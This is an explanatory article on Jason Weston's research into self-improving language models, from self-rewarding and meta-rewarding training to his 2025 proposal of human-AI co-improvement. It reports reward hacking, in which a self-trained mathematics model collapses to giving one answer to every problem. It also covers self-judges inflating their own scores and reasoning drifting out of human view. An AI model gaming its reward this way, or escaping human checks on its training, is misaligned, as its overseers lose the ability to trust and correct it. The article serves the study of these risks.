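# Jason Weston on self-improving AI and alignment beyond human feedback

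## The argument that human feedback limits AI, 2023 to January 2024

Jason Weston is a research scientist at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, and a visiting research professor at New York University. He studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and how they can improve themselves. From 2023, Weston and his co-authors argued that human judgments alone would keep a model near human level, and that models should therefore learn to judge and train themselves. But by December 2025, Weston and the AI researcher Jakob Foerster had called fully autonomous self-improvement the wrong goal and proposed "co-improvement", in which humans and AI do AI research together. The work is relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because most alignment methods in use rely on people to tell good answers from bad.

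Weston received a PhD in machine learning in 2000 and has worked at NEC Labs and Google, according to the biography in McGill NLP's notice of his July 2024 talk, *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models*. The biography also lists a Test of Time award for a 2008 paper with Ronan Collobert. The two trained one neural network on several language tasks at once, so that learning one task would help with the others, and the same idea reappears in the 2024 argument. Weston also worked for years on dialogue systems, the subject of an earlier talk at Princeton, *Putting together the threads of conversational AI*.

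Few statements of the view are Weston's alone. The three papers that present it up to January 2024 have eight, four and seven authors, and their claims belong to each group as a whole. Weston is listed last in two of the three, a position that machine learning papers usually give to the senior researcher. The December 2025 position paper has two authors. The other sources are talk abstracts and a few remarks to the press. The July 2024 talk helps with attribution because Weston presented the methods of December 2023 and January 2024 as one line of work, under the name "self-alignment".

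### How people's judgments train a model

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, which is a different skill from answering requests well. Developers close much of the gap with human feedback, which consists of people's judgments about which answers are better. In their slides for *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues give an example in which a model writes four answers to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. Answer A starts to explain gravity, B starts to explain war, C describes the moon as a natural satellite, and D begins with people going to the moon. Annotators ranked D first and C second, with A and B tied for last. This ranking yields five pairs of a better and a worse answer, because A and B are tied and don't form a pair.

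In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such pairs to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then freeze the reward model. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (commonly PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The annotators never see most of the answers that shape the final model.

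Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Take the pair in which D beats B. The quantity that matters is the margin

log p(D) − log p(B),

where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer, given the request. If the margin is negative, the model is more likely to talk about war than about the people who went to the moon. DPO raises the margin, measured against a copy of the model from before training.

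A language model can also do the grading. In this method, called LLM-as-a-judge, the model is given a request, an answer and instructions for scoring. In the January 2024 paper, it awards up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and writes a short justification before giving the total. Because grading this way is another instruction-following task, a single model can both answer and grade.

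### Two steps in 2023

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) took the first step in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*. They wanted a large set of requests paired with good answers, and reasoned that the web holds plenty of good answers to requests that nobody has written down. Starting from Meta's LLaMA model and 3,200 human-written examples, they trained a model to write the request that a given answer would fit, and ran it over 502,000 passages of web text. For a passage with a recipe, the model would write a request for that recipe. Another model, trained on the same 3,200 examples to answer requests, rated each pair on a five-point scale. The team kept the best pairs, trained an improved model on them, used that model to rate all the pairs again, and trained once more.

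With the rating, the model's quality rose steadily as the data grew, whereas adding unrated data brought no improvement. The 65-billion-parameter version won 83.7% of comparisons with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, as judged by GPT-4. Guanaco, a model of the same size that relied on 9,000 human-annotated examples, won 71.8%. Li and colleagues also checked the model's selections against an expert's labels and found that they were not very precise, but training on them still helped.

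This was still some way from learning beyond people, because humans had written all the answers and the model only chose among them. Large-scale annotation also still gave better results. With the newer Llama 2, the method reached 87.9% from about 3,000 annotated examples, while Meta's chat version of Llama 2 reached 92.7% with 1.4 million.

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, repeated DPO training using new answers from the model itself. DPO as first described trains a model on a fixed set of human preferences and then stops. Xu and colleagues took the trained model, generated four new answers to each of 20,000 further requests, scored them with a reward model, paired the best with the worst, and trained again on the old and new pairs together. On AlpacaFarm, a test bed for such methods, one extra round of this "Iterative DPO" raised the win rate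 against an OpenAI model from 50.2% to 53.6%. With the team's own training objective, the win rate rose from 52.0% to 54.7%. That objective was adapted from one that had improved dialogue systems.

The extra round used no new human labels, and the reward model stayed the same throughout, so a frozen reward model can still be useful for at least one more round after the first. In a further test, Xu and colleagues replaced human preferences with ones that language models had simulated. After two rounds, their own objective scored 54.5%, almost exactly what it had scored with human preferences. However, a language model also judged that test, and it may favor the same kinds of responses as the models that supplied the preferences.

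### The argument of January 2024

One of the 2023 papers had a model that graded its own training data, and the other had a loop that turned a model's own answers into new training pairs, with an outside reward model as grader. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, put the two together and gave the grader's job to the model itself. Their case for doing so runs roughly like this:

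1. Agents that outperform people need feedback that is better than human feedback, because otherwise the training signal is inadequate.
2. Developers commonly build reward models from human preferences, and the level of human performance may cap what those reward models can teach.
3. Developers freeze the reward model before they train the language model, so it cannot improve as the language model does.
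4. The language model should therefore act as its own judge, and training should improve its judging along with its answering.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" states its three premises with different degrees of confidence. Yuan and colleagues "posit" the need for superhuman feedback and write that human performance "may" be a bottleneck, while their point about the frozen reward model describes common practice. Even if all three premises are true, flaws in one judge don't prove that another is better. To fill this gap, they use an idea from Weston's 2008 work, that when one network learns several tasks, skill at one can carry over to the others. A model that gets better at following instructions may therefore also get better at grading responses, because grading is also a matter of following an instruction. In their experiment, both abilities improved over three rounds of training.

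The complaint about frozen reward models changed within months. In the abstract of the July 2024 version for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the objection is that reward models need additional human preference data to improve further (ICML proceedings, 2024). This describes practice more accurately, since developers can ask annotators to rank the newer model's answers and then retrain the reward model, as Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in the revised introduction. The remaining complaint is that every improvement in the reward model requires another round of human labour. In the same revision they also state the cap more firmly, hypothesising that training solely on human preferences will keep models from improving beyond human level. Their experiment could not test this, because the model they trained was still weaker than GPT-4 Turbo and than people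 at their best.

In the slides for the same conference, Yuan and colleagues give a simpler argument for the idea. They observe that language models keep improving if they get good judgments of their answers, and that language models can provide such judgments, so they suggest combining the two.

Each observation had some support, but not enough to establish the conclusion. The evidence for continued improvement came from repeated RLHF at Anthropic and Meta, where people supplied the new judgments, so it supports human feedback as much as it counts against it. As evidence that models judge well, the slides cite the use of GPT-4 as an evaluator, which researchers had accepted largely because its verdicts agreed with human ones. Together, the observations make it plausible that a model could do the annotators' work about as well as they do, but they don't establish whether it could do better.

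### Where human judgment sets a limit

Judging answers is often easier than producing them. Someone who could never write a good thriller can say which of two is better, and checking a finished sudoku is much faster than solving it. Preference data only requires annotators to judge. If they pick the best of four answers and training makes answers of that quality normal, the next four start from a higher level, and the process can continue past the point where the annotators could have written any of them. Human feedback therefore caps a model where people can no longer tell which answer is better, which may be above the level of human performance.

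In the paper, Yuan and colleagues discuss SPIN, another group's method, which always treats the human-written answer as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser. SPIN's inventors acknowledge that once the model writes as well as the human, it can learn nothing more from these pairs. Learning from human examples in this way strictly limits the model to human level, while learning from human preferences has a higher and less definite limit.

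The slides give a better reason than the abstract does to think that human feedback limits AI. As models' answers improve, people find them harder to assess, especially when the answers are long or require expert knowledge. By this reasoning, the limit depends on the subject, arriving early for a long medical opinion that takes a specialist hours to check, and late, or perhaps never, for answers that a quick test can verify. This seems to me the defensible part of the argument, and it is narrower than the claim that human feedback holds models at human level in every subject.

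The gap between judging and producing answers also explains how a model could learn from itself. A 2025 talk at the statistics conference AISTATS, *Understanding Inference Time Compute*, describes self-improvement as "sharpening", in which training shifts a model towards answers it already rates highly. Such gains draw on knowledge the model already has. Yuan and colleagues interpreted their own results similarly, having found no improvement in mathematics or logical reasoning.

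Sharpening works only as well as the ratings. Suppose a model has learned a wrong date for the moon landing. If it uses that date in an answer and then, as judge, gives the answer full marks for accuracy, the next round of training reinforces the error. Human annotators make mistakes too, but they are less likely to make the same ones as the model. Self-grading loses some of that independence. The grades can also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. The starting model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with the five-point prompt, but on only 26.6% with an earlier prompt that presented the same scale as multiple choice.

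It is also difficult to show that a judge has become superhuman. Yuan and colleagues measured their model's judging by its agreement with human rankings, and they included grading examples in its initial training only where the scores matched the human order. A judge that had surpassed people would sometimes be right when it disagreed with them, but the disagreement would lower its score on this measure. Agreement with people can show that a model is approaching human judgment, but showing that it has gone further requires another test, such as a problem with a known answer. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains from the process to "likely saturate". Later in 2024, in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues, including Weston, attributed the rapid saturation of such methods to their focus on improving answers at the expense of judging.

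### Better answers and answers people would endorse

"Alignment" has a narrow meaning in these papers. Li and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues use "self-alignment" to mean that a model helps produce the data that trains it to follow instructions. The January 2024 paper opens with the benefits of "aligning" models on human preference data, and the ICML version changes "aligning" to "training". In both versions, the stated benefit is better instruction following.

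That is a claim about capability. A claim about alignment in the wider sense would be that people would endorse the answers if they understood them and their consequences. The difference hardly matters for some tasks, such as writing proofs, where a judge that checks the work better than people do gives better feedback by anyone's standard. It matters more for the moon-landing question, because whether an explanation suits a six-year-old depends partly on what children and their parents want, and their preferences are the standard on that point. A very good judge might predict those preferences more accurately than a hurried annotator, but it could not correct them as it could correct a wrong date.

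Weston's own remarks concern capability. In October 2024, the Reuters report *Meta releases AI model that can check other AI models' work* (Paul, 2024) quoted him as hoping that AI would become better than "the average human" at checking its work. This is a lower and more plausible goal than superhuman feedback. Weston also called the ability to self-evaluate "basically crucial" to reaching a superhuman level.

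The papers offer much less on safety. Li and colleagues tried 30 potentially sensitive prompts and found mostly cautious answers, but their training data included no deliberate attempts to provoke harmful ones. In the ICML version, Yuan and colleagues state that no safety criteria explicitly constrained the reward, and they leave safety evaluation to future work. They hope that a judge that improves with each round could, "in the best case", catch dangerous answers that earlier rounds missed, and that feedback of higher quality than people's could make training data safer. The experiment did not measure whether the model graded for safety or whether its grades improved on safety as well as helpfulness, and both would be necessary for this to happen.

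## Models that judge their own answers, 2024 to early 2025

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that Meta had pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. They trained it on two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection in which people wrote requests and answers and ranked the answers. The first set had 3,200 requests with their top-ranked answers, and the second had 1,630 gradings that were written by a language model and agreed with the human rankings.

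Training on both sets produced the first model, M1. A round of self-training then went like this:

1. Llama 2-Chat, Meta's chat version of the same model, wrote new requests in the style of the Open Assistant ones.
2. M1 wrote four answers to each request.
3. M1 graded each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, and the team averaged the three scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages became a training pair. If the scores were equal, the team discarded the pair.
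5. DPO training on the pairs turned M1 into M2, which took over steps 2 and 3 in the next round.

In their conference slides, Yuan and colleagues show a request to explain contrastive learning, a machine learning technique, to a newcomer, and the model grades one answer 3 out of 5. Suppose this is answer A, one of four answers that the model grades three times each. A gets 3 every time, B gets 4, 4 and 5, C gets 2, 3 and 2, and D gets 4 every time, so the averages are 3, 4.33, 2.33 and 4. B has the highest average and C the lowest, so they form the training pair, and A and D are not used. Training then makes B more likely relative to C, though nobody checks whether B explains contrastive learning correctly.

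M1 produced 3,964 pairs in this way, and M2 produced 6,942, which were used to train the final model, M3. The model therefore trained on its own judgments only twice. Yuan and colleagues count three iterations because they include M1, which had seen only the Open Assistant data. The loop also relied on an outside model, Llama 2-Chat, to write the requests. Llama 2-Chat had been trained with large-scale human feedback, although the team showed in an appendix that the model in training could write the requests instead.

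### What improved in 2024

Most of the results came from two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with GPT-4 Turbo's and picks the better answer to each. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers out of 10.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of self-training | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
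| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench: mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other subjects | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |

The win rate doubled, and M3 finished ahead of Claude 2 (17.19%) and one version of GPT-4 (15.76%), both strong models of 2023. But the answers also more than doubled in length, and language-model judges tend to prefer long answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length may explain part of the gain. They also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and the later models did better there too. The gain was therefore probably not just a quirk of GPT-4's grading, though people may also be impressed by length.

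Self-training improved the judge much less than it improved the answers. The grading examples had already raised the judge's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training added three percentage points. Most of the judge's improvement therefore came from examples filtered using human rankings. Agreement with people also could not show that the judge was better than they were at judging answers.

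Gains in mathematics were small or absent. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy fell from 60.27% for M1 to 57.70% for M3. Yuan and colleagues attributed this to the Open Assistant requests, few of which call for reasoning. Poor judging may also have contributed, since a model that can't solve a problem often struggles to tell a correct solution from a wrong one.

In the limitations section, Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary and noted that they ran only three iterations in a single setting. They left open whether, and under what circumstances, the loop could lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting the measurement. They also did not test safety, and suggested using the judge to grade specifically for it.

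### Judging the judgments

Wu and colleagues blamed the rapid saturation of self-rewarding training on neglect of the judge. They also warned that a model could start to exploit the judge's mistakes. Their method, Meta-Rewarding, gives the same model a third role, as a "meta-judge" that compares gradings.

They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller and newer Meta model. For each request it wrote seven answers and graded each one 11 times. The team then took the answer whose grades varied most and had the model compare its gradings two at a time, choosing the one that applied the scoring instructions more accurately. They converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess. If two gradings have ratings m and n, the first beats the second with probability

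1 / (1 + e^(n − m)).

The highest-rated and lowest-rated gradings formed a pair, and DPO trained the model on pairs of gradings as well as pairs of answers.

Wu and colleagues also tried to stop answers from growing longer. They chose the shortest of the answers scoring near the top as the winner and the longest of those scoring near the bottom as the loser. Over four rounds, the win rate on a version of AlpacaEval 2.0 that corrects for length rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, while the average answer stayed at about 2,000 characters. This is better evidence of improvement than the 2024 self-rewarding result, because longer answers can't explain it. But the same training without the meta-judge reached 35.5%, so the meta-judge contributed about four of the 16.5 points.

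The meta-judge also developed a bias toward higher scores. It preferred the grading with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge learned to give higher grades, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The team trained the judge only in the first two rounds and trained only the model's answers in the last two. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last. The meta-judge had not solved the original problem, because nothing outside the model determined which grading was right.

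### Known answers as the signal

In April 2024, before the work on Meta-Rewarding, Pang, Yuan and colleagues dropped the judge for problems with known answers (*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*). They had Llama 2-Chat 70B write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K problems. A solution counted as a winner if its final number matched the answer in the dataset, and as a loser otherwise. They paired winners with losers, trained the model on the pairs, and repeated the process on the same problems.

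Ordinary DPO did poorly here. DPO rewards a growing margin between the two solutions, and the margin can grow while both become less likely. For example, if the log-probability of the correct solution falls from −50 to −60 and that of the wrong one falls from −52 to −80, the margin rises from 2 to 20, yet the model is now less likely to write the correct solution. Pang and colleagues therefore added a second term to the quantity that training minimizes:

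loss = DPO loss − α · log p(w) / |w|

Here p(w) is the probability of the correct solution, |w| is its length, and α sets the weight of the new term. The new term grows as the correct solution becomes less likely, which counteracts the fall in probability. After one round, accuracy was 73.1% with the new term and 61.8% without it.

Over four rounds, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. Training the same model directly on the human-written solutions gave only 63.5%, so the model learned more from its own attempts, sorted by a reliable check, than from imitating people's work. This is some of the best evidence in the group's 2024 work for moving beyond human examples, though it supports automatic checking rather than self-judgment. People still wrote the problems and the answers, and the check covered only the final number, so a solution that reached the right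 number through faulty reasoning could count as correct. The last round added only half a point, which Pang and colleagues read as a sign of an upper limit, especially with a fixed set of problems.

Most requests to a chatbot have no known correct answer to check a judge against. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) created known verdicts by building pairs of answers in which one should be worse. A model answers a request, then changes the request slightly and answers the changed version. For the newcomer who asked about contrastive learning, the changed request might be about transfer learning, a different technique. The second answer can be fluent and accurate, but it answers the wrong question, so the judge should prefer the first.

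The judge being trained then judged each pair 15 times, explaining its reasoning before choosing. The team trained it on one attempt per pair that reached the right verdict, and dropped pairs that had none. The requests came from real users and another company's model, Mixtral, wrote the answers, but no one labeled any preferences.

After five rounds of training, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had improved from 75.4% to 88.3% on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers. Similar training with about 10,000 human annotations reached 85.6%, though the model trained on human data was still better at judging reasoning, scoring 86.7% against 81.0%. Agreement with human raters rose from 65.5% to 71.0% on HelpSteer2, but only from 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-Bench. This may be because the constructed pairs teach a judge to notice when an answer misses the question, which helps less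 when both answers address it and people simply prefer one.

### Weston's public account

Weston made his remarks to Reuters about AI that checks its work better than the average human when Meta released the Self-Taught Evaluator in October 2024. Two of the researchers also told Paul that reliable evaluation of AI by AI could lead to autonomous agents that learn from their own mistakes. The results support a more modest claim, that synthetic data can replace human preference labels in training a good judge. They don't show that the judge was better than people, and on MT-Bench it performed about as well as GPT-4.

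Weston's emphasis was moving toward reasoning. Weston's keynote at a NeurIPS workshop, *Self-Training Methods for System 2 Reasoning* (2024), took its title from the distinction between quick, associative thinking ("System 1") and slower, deliberate thinking ("System 2"). Weston used the same distinction in the spring 2025 lecture at Berkeley, "Learning to Self-Improve & Reason with LLMs". According to Altomare's attendee account, *Learning from the Future*, Weston described the research goal as an AI that "trains" itself as much as possible, and asked whether this could lead to superhuman abilities.

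Another attendee's notes, *Learning to self Improve & reason with llms*, include the claim that language models are better than most human labelers. If Weston put it that way, he went further than the 2024 papers supported. According to the same notes, a language model may be a poor judge of code, mathematics and reasoning. They also list DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 trained with automatic checks of its answers. The lecture covered another method for general requests, where no such check exists. It trains a model to write out thoughts before answering. The thoughts made its answers worse at first, but after training in which a language model judged the results, its answers were better than those of a model that replied directly.

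The lecture also covered EvalPlanner, which applies this kind of reasoning to judging. Like the Self-Taught Evaluator, it uses answers to slightly changed requests so that the correct verdict is known, but its judge writes a plan for the evaluation before carrying it out. According to the notes, judging worked better with a plan than without one, leaving the plan's form open worked best, and EvalPlanner achieved the best results on RewardBench. Both judges therefore learned from verdicts known to be right or wrong, whereas the 2024 self-rewarding model had only its own scores to learn from.

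### Independent tests

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct outside test of the original recipe in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They repeated the recipe on Mistral-7B, a model a tenth the size of Llama 2 70B, and compared two ways of measuring the model's preferences. The first was to ask the model to grade the answers. The second was to check which answer DPO training had made more likely, relative to a reference model. If training works as intended, the two measures should usually agree.

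The two signals disagreed on about half of the pairs in every round, roughly as often as they would by chance. On new pairs, the disagreement rate rose from 49.5% in the first round to 52.5% in the third. Even on pairs used for training in the previous round, it stayed between 48% and 50%. Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have become a better judge, so that its judgments now differ from its earlier ones, in which case the previous round trained on bad labels. Or its judging may not have improved much. Either would weaken the case that better judging and better answers reinforce each other. When the researchers trained the model to make the two signals agree, and used only the pairs on which they agreed, its answers improved more.

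Some results from Wu and colleagues suggest that the problem depends on which answers the judge compares. After four rounds, their self-rewarding baseline agreed with GPT-4 on only 53% of pairs of answers from the starting model, with ties removed. When the judge chose the best and worst of seven answers, GPT-4 agreed with the choice 78% of the time. A weak judge can apparently still supply useful training data if it only has to tell the best answers from the worst.

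Longer training can also make accuracy collapse. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by majority vote. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and each solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. Early in training, this worked about as well as using the correct answers, and the model's accuracy on held-out competition problems roughly doubled at its peak. But on the largest training set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

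Reward hacking caused the collapse. The reward measured agreement among the 32 solutions, and the easiest way to make them agree was to give the same answer to every problem. By the end, the model was writing near-random text followed by almost the same final answer, regardless of the problem. Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop.

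This result only partly applies to Weston's method. A self-rewarding model grades answers against written criteria, so repeating one answer to every request should earn poor marks as long as the judge still works. Yuan and colleagues also ran two short rounds of DPO rather than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning with a constantly updated reward. But both methods reward a stand-in for quality that the model produces, and the drift toward top marks in Meta-Rewarding shows that such a stand-in can degrade within two rounds. That drift is more likely to lead to a plateau than a collapse, because a judge that gives nearly every answer a 5 provides little signal for further training. This evidence doesn't settle whether a self-rewarding model would collapse in a much longer run.

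Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, studied how a model can learn from its own answers to problems it can't yet solve. They trained very small models on tasks such as adding numbers and finding a route through connected rooms, then raised the difficulty step by step. On both tasks, models that trained on their own answers to the harder problems improved little or not at all. Models did much better when the team split a hard problem into easier ones, had the model solve those, and combined the results into a training answer. With this method, models went from adding numbers of at most seven digits to adding numbers of up to 23.

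These experiments bear on whether a model can teach itself skills it lacks, but they don't test the self-rewarding judge, because no model graded anything in them. They suggest that much depends on how reliable the model is at the start. In the route-finding task, a model that solved 99.4% of single rooms later averaged 80.9% on layouts of two to 13 rooms. One that began at 79.9% reached only 19.4%, because its mistakes on single rooms carried over into the answers it trained on.

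## From self-improvement to research shared with humans, 2025

By early 2025, Weston's group had built models that graded their own answers and judge models trained on verdicts known in advance. Most of the tasks still came from people, or from models imitating people's requests. During 2025, the group had models write the tasks too, along with a way to check the answers. In December, Weston and Foerster argued that people should stay in the process.

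### Tasks a model sets itself

In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) trained an agent (a language model that uses software tools over several steps) on tasks it wrote itself. In one setting, the agent does customer service for an online shop. It first explores the shop's records, then writes a task in four parts: an instruction, a short program that checks the outcome, an example solution and three examples of failure. The task is kept only if the program accepts the solution and rejects all three failures. The same model then attempts the tasks that were kept and trains on its successful attempts.

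This training raised the average success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, from 12.0% to 23.5% on existing tests. An earlier method, in which the model also judged the results itself, reached only 12.9%. The methods also differ in how they create tasks, so the checking program may not explain the whole gap. Only 5.2% of the model's tasks passed the strict checks, and many of those were still impossible to complete, such as a request to return "one of my latest orders" without specifying which.

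In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) took the answers from documents. One model plays two roles. As Challenger, it reads a document and writes a question that the document can answer. As Reasoner, it must answer without seeing the document. For example, one passage gives the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the Earth's distance from the Sun. Early in training, the Challenger's question was what the Moon's diameter is. A later question was how far away a Sun-sized star must be for a moon like ours, orbiting at 374,000 km, to cover it exactly. The Reasoner has to infer that the star and moon must look the same size, which puts the star about 150 million km away.

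The Challenger earns most when the Reasoner gets about half its attempts right. If p is the share of correct attempts, the reward for a valid question is

exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02).

The Challenger earns the full reward of 1 when the Reasoner answers a question correctly in four of eight attempts, about 0.37 when only one attempt is correct, and about 0.04 when all eight are. As the Reasoner improves, the Challenger therefore has to write harder questions to keep its reward high.

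SPICE raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, from 35.8% to 44.9% on a set of mathematics and reasoning tests. In a separate comparison, the model scored 43.9% after training with documents and 40.7% after training without them, so more than half of the gain came without documents. Liu and colleagues argue that self-play without an outside source eventually stalls or collapses, because errors accumulate and the questioner knows nothing that the answerer doesn't. They describe SPICE as needing no human intervention, but it depended on web text, much of it written by people, as the 2023 backtranslation work had.

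A month before SPICE, the group published a method that relied on people more directly. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that about 27% of user messages in a large collection of ChatGPT conversations retried a request with feedback, such as asking for more detail. They had a model rewrite its original answer using the feedback, then used DPO to make the rewrite more likely than the original. They also proposed that future models "must learn from natural human interaction". Weston was the last author of this paper and joint last author of SPICE, so he was pursuing both approaches that autumn.

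### The case for co-improvement

Weston and Foerster (2025) placed the words "Self-Improving AI", struck out, above the title of *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, a short position paper without experiments, dated 5 December. They define self-improvement as people building an AI that improves itself with no human in the loop. In co-improvement, people build the first system and then do research with it, so that both get better. They call the autonomous goal "misguided" because they consider it neither the fastest nor the safest route to superintelligence.

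They argue that people and AI together should make faster progress than AI alone, because AI can't yet do all of AI research and the two are good at different things. They also point to past breakthroughs that combined new data with new methods. One paired ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the neural network AlexNet, and another paired human judgments of answers with RLHF. Researchers reached each one after much effort and many dead ends, so better research tools should bring the next one sooner.

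This history supports giving researchers better tools, but it can't show that joint research would beat automated research, because people led all of the work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes the opposing argument that fully autonomous self-improvement could bring the most dramatic gains, possibly faster than exponential growth. Collaboration may still be the quickest way to build a system that can do research alone, and that system may then progress faster without people.

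Weston and Foerster anticipate the objection that researchers already work with AI, and they acknowledge AI's help with their own paper. They reply that skills improve more when developers target them, as happened with coding. They therefore argue that developers should create benchmarks for research collaboration, collect training data for it and train models to do it better. The skills would include choosing a problem, designing experiments, analysing errors and writing up results. Weston and Foerster want better research rather than more papers, and they contrast this aim with "AI scientist" systems that automate the whole process. Foerster co-wrote *The AI Scientist*, a 2024 paper that presented such a system.

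Coding is easier to train, though, because a test can show within seconds whether a program works. It may take months to find out whether a conversation with an AI led a researcher to a better idea, and a researcher may enjoy the conversation without learning anything from it. Weston and Foerster call for new benchmarks but don't propose a particular one. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), from Google DeepMind, lends some support to their view that collaboration needs deliberate effort. It argues that cooperation is unlikely to emerge from training that treats the world as a fixed source of feedback.

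They argue that shared research is safer because people who take part in each step can see what is happening and steer it. People and AI would also develop safety methods together. For example, an AI that surpassed people at machine learning theory might help them prove that a system is safe.

### Kinds of self-improvement and their open problems

Weston and Foerster use "self-improvement" for much more than a machine that redesigns itself. They sort its meanings by what the system changes, and list unsolved problems for each:

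| Kind | What the system changes | Open problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Weights | Needs much data and computing power; weak on unfamiliar cases |
| Self-training on its own outputs | Weights, training data | Computing cost; reward hacking; drift from human reasoning |
| Self-made tasks and self-play | Weights, training data | Wrong or poor tasks; too little variety; skills that don't carry over to real tasks |
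| Self-evaluation and self-reward | Weights, training data, objective | Value alignment; unreliable self-judgment |
| Changes to its own algorithm or architecture | Weights, objective, architecture, code | Efficiency; safety and correctness; changes that people can't interpret |
| Recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs its successors | Everything | Still theoretical in 2025; safety |
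| Loose use in the media and industry | Unclear | Conceptual confusion |

Several of these problems had already appeared in experiments. The mathematics model that learned to give the same answer to every problem was an example of reward hacking. A model's reasoning can drift from human reasoning when only the final answer earns a reward, because nothing keeps the steps in a form that people can follow. People then lose one way of checking the model.

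Self-reward can fail because the model judges its own outputs unreliably or because it judges them by a standard that people reject. Better judging would fix the first problem, but it could make the second, a failure of value alignment, worse because the model would pursue that standard more effectively.

The table leaves out how much people take part, although the paper's main argument depends on it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a later survey, also classifies methods by how far the loop runs on its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats recursive improvement as a process that can include people, and calls for a clear account of how much they do and where. By that standard, co-improvement could be a form of recursive improvement. It differs from autonomous self-improvement in which decisions people keep, but Weston and Foerster list activities to share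 without settling which decisions those should be.

They also warn that self-improvement without appropriate guidance is "fraught with danger for humankind", from misuse to misalignment. An autonomous system could have a misspecified goal and, for instance, "solve AI" without taking account of human needs. They don't estimate how likely these outcomes are. Human involvement should help most with misspecified goals, since people can notice a bad result and change the instructions. It helps less with misuse, because the person working with the AI may be the one who intends harm.

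The paper favours open research, with some restrictions where publication could cause harm, and warns against citing misuse to justify secrecy when the real motive is competition. Openness was also in question at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg had written in July 2025 of "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" while signalling more caution about open source, according to The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI*.

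### How much Weston's view changed

The struck-out title suggests a reversal. According to an attendee, Weston described the research goal in spring 2025 as an AI that trains itself as much as possible. By December, he and Foerster were criticising the effort to remove people from the loop as quickly as possible.

But much stayed the same. Weston and Foerster still expect success to produce "a superintelligence system with ability to self-improve". Two days after the paper's date, Weston was due to give a NeurIPS keynote called *Self-challenging agents can improve their own reasoning* (2025). On 12 December he gave a talk at Columbia University, *Self-Improvement of LLMs* (2025), whose abstract argues that fully intelligent systems will "self-improve across all aspects of their makeup". The abstract covers self-challenging, self-rewarding and meta-rewarding but doesn't mention collaboration.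 Weston may have written it well before the talk, and the "key challenges" he planned to discuss could have included human involvement.

This continuity could mean that only the emphasis changed, but that wouldn't explain Weston and Foerster's claim that the autonomous goal is wrong. The September work with real users supports the idea of a change in emphasis, since it had brought people back into the group's methods before the position paper appeared. Weston and Foerster also ask researchers to put "some of our focus" on collaboration, which leaves room for the older methods.

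Separating the end from the means best explains the evidence. The Columbia abstract is a prediction about what fully intelligent systems will be able to do, while the position paper is mainly about how people should build them. Weston can consistently expect self-improving AI and want people to take part in every step towards it. But he did reverse his view on one point, as he no longer treated less human involvement as progress in itself. Because the position paper is joint work, it is hard to tell how much of this came from Weston and how much from Foerster.

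The division still leaves a tension, because Weston and Foerster also want people to be "always a necessary" part of decision-making. If the finished system can improve itself, people will be necessary only if someone requires their participation, and they don't explain who would do that or how.

### Replies and competing views

In *Import AI 437*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve. He quoted the television series *The Wire*: "You want it to be one way, but it's the other way". He suggested that AI researchers who saw automated research coming were perhaps expressing "their anxiety in the form of a position".

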